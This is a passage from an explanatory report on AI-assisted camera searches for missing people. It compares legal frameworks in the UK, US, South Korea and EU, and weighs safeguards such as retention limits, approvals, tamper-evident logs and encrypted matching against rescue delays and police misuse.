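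William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plan in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), but listed questions it leaves open, including how the law will define necessity and proportionality and whether the new body will have enough money. According to the same statement, the government had not yet introduced the Police Reform Bill in mid-November. The data protection regulator, the ICO, supports police use of face recognition if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent (*Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, 2026).

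Liberty, which brought the Bridges case, wants police to give at least 14 days' public notice of live searches, Computer Weekly reports. This would prevent police from starting a live search in an emergency unless the law made an exception. Scotland makes its own policing law, and its government intends to settle the legal basis for live search before police begin using it, according to Computer Weekly's *Scottish minister clarifies police facial-recognition approach* (2026).

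### The United States: is it a search at all?

The Fourth Amendment generally requires American police to get a warrant for a search. If looking through camera data doesn't count as a search under the amendment, then the amendment doesn't require a warrant for it, whether or not there is an emergency.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI had obtained 127 days of phone-mast records on a robbery suspect, with about 101 locations a day. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that getting seven days or more of such records is a search and generally requires a warrant. The majority said it was not questioning conventional tools "such as security cameras". Two hours of street video of one woman covers far less time than the records in Carpenter.

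Looking through a city's whole camera archive may count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In 2020 Baltimore's police hired a company to photograph most of the city from aeroplanes, once a second in daylight, and keep the pictures for 45 days. Each person appeared as a single dot. In *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), a federal appeals court ruled by eight votes to seven that accessing the data was a search, because police could follow the dots from place to place, deduce who people were from where they went, and combine the tracks with footage from cameras on the ground.

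Judges have been more lenient towards plate readers. Two drivers sued Norfolk, Virginia, whose 176 Flock cameras had recorded one of them 526 times in about four and a half months. In January 2026 a federal judge ruled for the city, finding that the cameras did not capture all of a driver's movements. The judge left open whether the outcome could be different if the network grows.

Four sightings a day is far fewer than the 101 daily location points in *Carpenter*. But if an American city ever indexed pedestrians as often as cameras film South Korean office workers, about 100 times a day, the number of sightings would favour the plaintiffs.

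Courts disagree about searches that start with data on everyone near a place. Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia got a warrant for Google's location data on all phones nearby, which led them to Okello Chatrie. The appeals court that had ruled on Baltimore upheld his conviction in 2025, but its judges disagreed about why. Another appeals court had held in 2024 that such "geofence" warrants are unconstitutional. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear Chatrie's appeal, so its ruling decides what police may do with such phone data.

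### The American emergency exception

Even if a camera search counts as a search under the Fourth Amendment, police can run it without waiting for a warrant in an emergency. The Supreme Court allows this when they have an objectively reasonable basis for believing that someone is seriously injured or about to be. *Carpenter* says that the warrant rule has exceptions for emergencies, and mentions child abductions and active shootings. *Case v. Montana*, decided in January 2026, involved officers who entered the home of a man who had threatened suicide. The court ruled unanimously that the reasonable-basis standard is enough and that police don't need probable cause, the stronger ground required for a warrant.

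Courts judge whether there was an emergency by the facts officers knew, not by their motives. A dishonest reason therefore doesn't make a search illegal during a real emergency, but an officer's worry alone isn't enough to justify one. The Texas sheriff who defended the nationwide plate search on safety grounds would have had trouble showing an emergency more than two weeks after the abortion. No judge had to decide that, because courts generally haven't required a warrant for plate searches.

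The exception ends when the emergency does. It would cover looking for the missing woman, but it may not cover the index that makes the search possible, because the city records everyone before any emergency exists. In the Baltimore case, the judges treated police access to the data as the search. That reasoning favours the city, because officers could keep the index and open it only with a warrant or in an emergency. But the judges also objected to collecting records on everyone without a warrant. No appeals court appears to have ruled on a city-wide index of pedestrians.

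Federal law lets phone companies give police a customer's location without a warrant if the companies believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require them to. In 2007 an abductor killed Kelsey Smith, an 18-year-old from Kansas, and her phone company took four days to release her phone's location. Kansas and many other states have since passed laws that require companies to give police a phone's location in such emergencies.

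Some states restrict the camera technology itself but make exceptions for missing people. Washington State bars police from using live face recognition or persistent tracking unless they have a warrant, face an emergency or obtain a court order to find or identify a missing person. Since July 2025, Virginia has allowed plate-reader searches only for listed purposes, which include missing or endangered people, and it requires police to delete the data after 21 days unless they are needed for an investigation. New Hampshire requires police to delete a plate reading within three minutes if it produces no alert, but the alerts may include missing people. Police there could get an alert if the woman's car passed a reader tonight, but they couldn't look up where it was an hour ago.

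### South Korea

Under South Korea's Missing Children Act, police do not need a judge's approval to search cameras for a missing child under 18, a missing person with an intellectual, autistic or mental disability, or a missing dementia patient. The Act requires police to start searching without delay after a report, and lets the head of a police station ask other bodies for phone locations, street video, and transit and payment records. Police may use this data only to find the person, and must destroy it once it has served that purpose.

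Other adults fall outside that law. Police can get an adult's phone location in an emergency, for instance after a person in danger has asked someone for help, but not merely because a family is worried. Video is easier to obtain. The Personal Information Protection Act restricts cameras in public places to purposes such as preventing crime and managing traffic. It allows a city to share the footage for another purpose when someone's life or safety clearly and urgently requires it. It also allows sharing for criminal investigations, so Seoul can extend its search system to criminal cases without a new law.

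None of these provisions was written with AI in mind, and their safeguards control who receives the footage but not how software searches it. Even on Jeju, where a provincial department must approve each request, no court or independent body is involved.

The privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, distinguishes between a picture and the data that software extracts from it to identify someone. It treats the extracted data as sensitive, so an operator generally needs consent or a specific legal basis to use it. Clothing is much harder to fit into that category, so a search for a grey T-shirt faces fewer legal obstacles than a search for a face. The regulator recommends keeping video for 30 days when an operator can't work out the shortest period it needs. Jeju can therefore argue for 60 days, but it has to justify the longer period.

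The regulator has been fairly tolerant of government uses. In 2022 it examined the justice ministry's use of millions of travellers' face images to develop an AI system for airports. It found that immigration law allowed this, but fined the ministry one million won, about $800 at the time, for not disclosing a contractor.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, adds duties such as risk management and human oversight for "high-impact" systems. The high-impact category includes the analysis of biometric data for criminal investigation and arrest. Searching for a missing patient by clothing appears to fall outside that description because it involves no crime and, on the regulator's reading, no biometric data.

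### The rules side by side

| Search | Who approves | Time limit | Permitted purposes | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, live biometric search by police | Judge or independent authority, where a national law allows the search | If urgent, request within 24 hours | Missing people and certain victims, imminent threats, suspects in 16 kinds of crime | All data and results at once if the authority refuses |
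| EU, recorded biometric search by police, from December 2027 | Nobody outside the police for a missing person; a court or administrative authority for a suspect | Request within 48 hours for a suspect | A link to a crime, a threat of one or a specific missing person | Data linked to the search if the authority refuses |
| London, live face search | Senior police officer | Set for each operation | Hotspots for crime or missing people, protected events and sites, intelligence about a sought person | Non-matches at once, watchlist within a day |
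| US Constitution | Nobody in an emergency; otherwise a judge, if the use counts as a search | Until the emergency ends | Any lawful police purpose | No general rule |
| Washington State, live face search | Judge, except in an emergency | Set by the warrant or order | Crimes with a warrant, emergencies, missing people | Set by each agency |
| Virginia, plate readers | No judge | None for starting a search | Listed purposes, including missing or endangered people | After 21 days, unless an investigation needs the data |
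| South Korea, missing child, disabled person or dementia patient | Head of the police station, who asks the camera operator | Search must start without delay | Finding that person | Once police no longer need the data; 30 days is the default for stored video |

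## Technical and organisational limits on searches

An officer can still run an illegal search unless something in the system prevents it. Cities can build limits into the software and into the way staff use it, and most of these would delay a rescuer by a few minutes at most.

### How long to keep the data

Short retention periods limit how much an officer, or someone who steals the data, can learn about a person's habits. If cameras record someone 100 times a day, a 30-day index holds 3,000 sightings of that person and a 48-hour index holds 200. Short retention barely affects a rescue if the family calls within hours, but if police start looking after the relevant sightings have been deleted, as on Jeju, the index can't help them.

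Flock based its new seven-day default retention period on its own data. Langley says that officers run over 90% of searches without a full plate within a week, but doesn't say how many of the later searches solved a case. The ACLU recommends a 48-hour limit. It also warns about Evidence Mode, a new Flock feature that lets detectives keep data for an active case past the deadline. This feature could lengthen retention if it keeps everything a search covers rather than only the few results police select. A single search for a person can cover everyone who walked through a district, so police should keep only confirmed sightings.

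### Indexing only after a request

A city can keep ordinary video for a short time and compute embeddings only after someone approves a search, so that no searchable record of everyone exists beforehand. Seoul advertises how fast its system analyses footage, which suggests that the system does at least part of the analysis on request.

Whether this is fast enough depends on how early the report comes. If someone walks at 3 km/h in a city like Seoul, ten machines could index all the relevant footage from the first half hour in under three minutes. After three hours, indexing the relevant footage within ten minutes would take over 500 machines, more than twice as many as a permanent index of the whole city needs. If the report comes late, searchers would have to start with cameras near the door the person left by and try to trace the route from there.

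The limit also has a gap. Anyone who copies the video and has suitable software can index it without asking.

### Limits on area and time

The software can reject any request that covers cameras the person could not have reached since they were last seen. This limit would have blocked the Texas search of 83,345 cameras, and searching a smaller area also produces fewer false matches. It can hinder a rescue if the person has taken a bus, so a transit record or a confirmed sighting should be enough to widen the search.

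Cities often don't know how widely others search their cameras. *Pflugerville Kills Flock Camera Deal After 1.6 Million Outside Searches Surface* (Petrovich, 2026) reports that a resident's records request in Pflugerville, Texas, revealed the searches. Unlike Flock's new offence filter, a limit on distance works even when the searcher lies about the offence.

Ferguson suggested to NPR that lawmakers restrict surveillance near sensitive sites such as abortion clinics. A search map could leave out such sites, but rescuers would need a way to add them back because a confused patient may well walk to a hospital.

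### Approval and later review

Having a second person review each request before the software runs it can stop an officer from acting alone. In Jeju, a provincial department already approves police requests. American critics want a judge to review such requests. *Flock Safety Says It Will Totally Be Better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) quotes Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, who calls Flock's changes "window dressing" because officers still decide whom to search for. EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) calls for a warrant, at a minimum, for any search of a particular vehicle's past movements.

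In an emergency, a duty supervisor outside the police could approve a search by phone. If nobody answered within two minutes, the search would start anyway and a reviewer would examine it the next day.

Evidence on review is mixed. Savannah's police fired six employees in August 2026 after Flock's audit function exposed misuse, Rankin and Lauer report. But the Institute for Justice (2026), drawing on its lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, says audits can't work when the people assigned to them are understaffed. Suppose reviewers check a random share *r* of searches and recognise every improper one they see. The chance of catching an officer who runs *k* improper searches is

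1 − (1 − *r*)ᵏ

Reviewing a random 1% of searches would almost certainly catch the Georgia police chief who ran about 600, but would have only a 1% chance of catching an officer who ran one. Missing-person searches are rare enough to review in full. Seoul runs about 400 searches of all kinds a year, which would take 133 hours to review at 20 minutes each.

### Removing people from the watchlist

When police find a person on a live watchlist, the system should delete the entry from every camera. Entries should also expire after, say, 12 hours unless someone renews them. Otherwise the system keeps tracking a patient who is safely home. In 2018, deputies in California held Brian Hofer and his brother at gunpoint because their rental car was still on a list of stolen vehicles after police had recovered it.

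Automatic expiry could also end a search too soon. On Jeju, officers closed reports on people who were still missing, and with automatic expiry, closing a report would have erased the person's entry. A second officer should therefore have to see or speak to the person before a report is closed.

### Blocked words

Some systems refuse queries that contain certain words, to prevent searches by race or religion. If a query contains a blocked word, Flock's software searches none of the agency's data, according to Colwell's *Update to California Agencies from Flock Safety*. Officers got past a similar filter on search reasons by entering vague reasons. EFF found no sign that any department had flagged the searches that used slurs for Romani people.

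Filtering text descriptions by skin colour is also difficult because "black" and "white" can describe clothing. Blocking the word "black" would stop a search for a black coat, so a filter has to check the whole phrase to block "black man" but allow "black coat". These restrictions have little effect on rescuers when the family has a photo, since an image query contains no words. Without a photo, skin colour may be the most useful detail a relative can give, and a supervisor could permit the word for that search.

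### Logs that outsiders can read

Langley says more than 1,500 agencies publish a Flock transparency page with their policies and search activity. A public log of person searches could list the time, the number of cameras, the approver, the outcome and a code in place of the officer's name, while only an independent auditor would see names and photos. The log would not hinder rescuers, and residents could use it to notice an officer who runs welfare searches at midnight and never finds anyone.

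The operator must not be able to edit the log unnoticed. Have I Been Flocked says that six Flock employees had administrator-level access to the system in Dunwoody, Georgia. One remedy is to give each entry a code computed from its contents and the previous code:

codeₙ = *H*(entryₙ, codeₙ₋₁)

*H* is a function whose output changes completely if one character of the input changes. If the city publishes the latest code every day, changing an old entry means that the codes published after it no longer match the log.

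Police could also notify people they have searched for. In a missing-person search, police know the person's identity, so an office outside the police could write to that person afterwards.

### Matching on the camera

A camera with its own processor can compare passers-by with a short watchlist and send an alert only when someone matches. It discards everyone else's data immediately, so there is no central record of them to leak or search. Phones already match faces on their own chips.

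When cameras themselves check passers-by against a search list, rescuers cannot search earlier footage, as with any live search. The list is also stored on many street devices that thieves can reach, so the city should send it only to cameras in the search area. Residents would still have to trust that the cameras send out nothing but matches, unless an independent inspector checks their software.

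### Matching encrypted embeddings

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A server can use it to calculate similarity scores from encrypted embeddings, and only the holder of a secret key can decrypt the scores. Encrypting the embeddings is useful because attackers can reconstruct a recognisable face from an unencrypted one.

If *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th number in the query's embedding and **c**ᵢ is the list of *i*-th numbers from all the stored embeddings, then

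all scores = *y*₁**c**₁ + *y*₂**c**₂ + … + *y*ₔ**c**ₔ

The server stores each **c**ᵢ encrypted and adds up the encrypted terms. Multiplication is slow on encrypted data, so *IDFace* (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2025) replaces each number in an embedding with −1, 0 or 1, which leaves only additions and subtractions. Searching a million encrypted faces took between 0.126 and 0.753 seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 0.063 seconds without encryption. On a standard benchmark, with false positives in 1% of searches, the fastest setting found 95.2% of the people, compared with 96.4% without encryption.

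Search time grows in proportion to the number of faces. If a city's cameras record 50 million faces a day, searching one day's faces on one such machine would take 6 to 38 seconds, which is quick enough for an emergency.

In that speed test the server could read the query. *Lightweight, Practical Encrypted Face Recognition with GPU Support* (De Micheli, Hafiz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that encrypts the query as well, and the server returns only "match" or "no match". Not counting network time, the system searches about 65,000 faces in under a second on one graphics card, and about 524,000 on several. But by the paper's figures, a million encrypted faces would fill roughly 160 gigabytes of a graphics card's memory, compared with two gigabytes if unencrypted.

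Encryption would have made leaks like the one at SenseNets far less harmful, but it doesn't stop an officer with a valid login from running an improper search. If the privacy regulator held the key, police could get no results without its cooperation. A city could encrypt a day's index this way and keep it for late reports, provided that someone is on duty at night to release results.

### A patient reported missing at 7:00

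Suppose a man with dementia lives in a city with Seoul's density of cameras and ten machines for indexing video. His daughter heard the door at 6:30, calls the police at 7:00 and has a photo of him in the coat he is wearing. With all the limits in place, the search might go like this:

| Time | Step | Who approves | What the software searches | What it deletes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | A call handler opens a case and takes the photo | Nobody | Nothing | Nothing |
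| 7:04 | An officer requests a search within 400 metres of the door | City duty supervisor, within two minutes, or review the next day | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| 7:06 | The software indexes the video and ranks the results | Already approved | 100 cameras since 6:30, about 60 hours of video | Nothing |
| 7:07 | The daughter confirms a picture, and the operator follows the trail | Already approved | Cameras he could have reached from each sighting | Rejected results |
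| 7:15 | Officers set out, and nearby cameras start live matching | Duty supervisor | Passers-by within a kilometre of the last sighting | Unmatched people, at once |
| When found | A second officer confirms that he is safe | Second officer | Nothing | Watchlist entry and index, except confirmed sightings |
| Next day | A reviewer compares the request with the emergency call, and the city notifies him and his daughter | Reviewer outside the police | The log | Confirmed sightings, after 30 days |

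The request, approval and indexing add about four minutes. If no camera near the door shows him, the operator must ask to search everywhere he could have walked. By 7:10 that is some 570 hours of video, and approval and indexing add about eight minutes more. The total delay is 4 to 12 minutes, or 2% to 7% of the 184 minutes the Anyang search took, but it could still matter if he is walking towards a river.

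### An officer with a false welfare reason

Suppose an officer wants to find his former girlfriend. At 23:00 he types "welfare check", uploads her photo and selects the cameras around her flat.

| Control | What happens | Does it catch him? |
|---|---|---|
| Short retention | He sees two days of her movements instead of a month | No |
| Indexing on request | He waits a minute | No |
| Area and time limits | Her street is within the limits, but distant cities are not | No |
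| Second person's approval | The supervisor asks which call led to the request | Yes, unless nobody answers and the search starts anyway |
| Review the next day | The reviewer finds no call and no missing person | Yes, but he already knows where she is |
| Watchlist expiry | His alert ends after 12 hours unless he renews it | Only if someone questions the renewal |
| Blocked words | A photo contains none | No |
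| Public log | One search looks ordinary | Only if he repeats it |
| Matching on the camera | A camera alerts him when she passes | No |
| Encrypted matching | He gets a result if the key holder releases it | Only if the key holder checks the case |
| Notice to the person | She learns that police searched for her | Yes, afterwards |

Controls can catch an officer who gives a false reason for a search by comparing that reason with records the officer didn't write, such as the emergency call log. Requiring a case number is a weaker control because the officer can enter a real number from an unrelated case. Techlicious reports that Flock's audit tool flags an officer who searches for the same license plate under several case numbers. Searches by photo or clothing have no plate number to match, so the tool would have to compare the pictures and descriptions to detect repeated searches for the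 same person.

None of this stops a violent husband who reports his wife missing, because the call is real.

### Limits the operator can remove

Many critics doubt that such limits will last, because whoever installs them can remove them. On this view, the only way to protect people is not to build the system. EFF asks what would stop Flock from reversing its reforms, and the ACLU says it may be impossible to make such a system fully protect civil rights. Removing a limit may take one change to a setting, while building a camera network takes years and requires budget votes that residents can oppose.

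Limits on searches can be reversed, and surveillance contracts can be hard to end. British police chiefs reversed a stricter face-matching threshold within a month of ordering it. In Troy, New York, a Flock contract renewed automatically against the council's wishes, and the mayor declared a public safety emergency to keep 26 cameras running, according to Stop Flock's *Articles & Evidence*. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board (2026) warned that new proposals would put the city's plate readers, fixed cameras, community video feeds and drones on one company's platform. A city that relied on one company for all of these would find it hard to leave if the company broke a promise.

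Some limits on searches are much harder to remove than others. A police chief can lengthen the retention period in an afternoon without telling anyone, but if a statute gives the key to an independent regulator, removing that limit requires new legislation, which is public. Deletion also limits future governments, which can't search video that no longer exists. Watford reports that more than a dozen US states have laws on plate readers, and these bind police more firmly than a supplier's default does.

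A city that decides not to build a search system can still build one later, because most cities already have the cameras and software can make them searchable. Without a system, however, some missing patients will not be found. The case for building one with a regulator holding the key depends on that regulator being able to refuse the police. In Moscow or Hong Kong a regulator would offer little protection, so the critics' conclusion that the system should not be built is safer there.

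### Cities that ended their contracts

Many American cities no longer trust the available limits on searches. The Institute for Justice (2026) counts 284 local governments that cancelled plate-reader contracts or let them lapse between January 2025 and 22 October 2026, excluding those that only paused or changed supplier. San Diego's council voted unanimously in November to end its Flock contract, around the time it emerged that an officer may have tracked a domestic-violence victim (NBC 7 San Diego, *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract*, 2026). Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract expire on 25 December (Focal News, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*, 2026).

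Mountain View, California, ended its Flock camera contract in February after unauthorised access to its data, according to *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026). *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras* (Stieber, 2026) reports that Tempe, Arizona, cancelled its contract even though officials said the cameras had helped police.

Flock told TechSpot (2026) that its new city contracts outnumber nonrenewals by about ten to one this year, but did not say how many it had signed. The same article cites a count of 165 cancellations in the first eight months of 2026. If those all counted as nonrenewals, Flock would have signed about 1,650 new cities. It has only some 5,000 communities as customers, so it is probably counting nonrenewals more narrowly.

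Cities differed in what they did next. Denver kept using plate readers but gave the contract to Axon (Breached.company, 2026). Aleksey (2026) reports in *Flock is out* that Albany, California, also rejected a smaller contract with Motorola. Englewood, Colorado, refused Axon's cameras. El Paso, Texas, shut down 150 cameras and now requires a council vote before officials install any more. Stanwood, Washington, switched its cameras off after a court ruled that the public could request their data, and plans to switch them on again because a new state law exempts the data from disclosure.

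Cancellations can also spread. The mayor of Richmond, Virginia, called the system "less useful" now that other local governments have left it. A missing driver who enters one of those areas will pass fewer readers, but most of these contracts ended too recently to show whether police now take longer to find people. A city that ends its plate-reader contract keeps its video cameras and crime-centre software, which police need to search for someone on foot.
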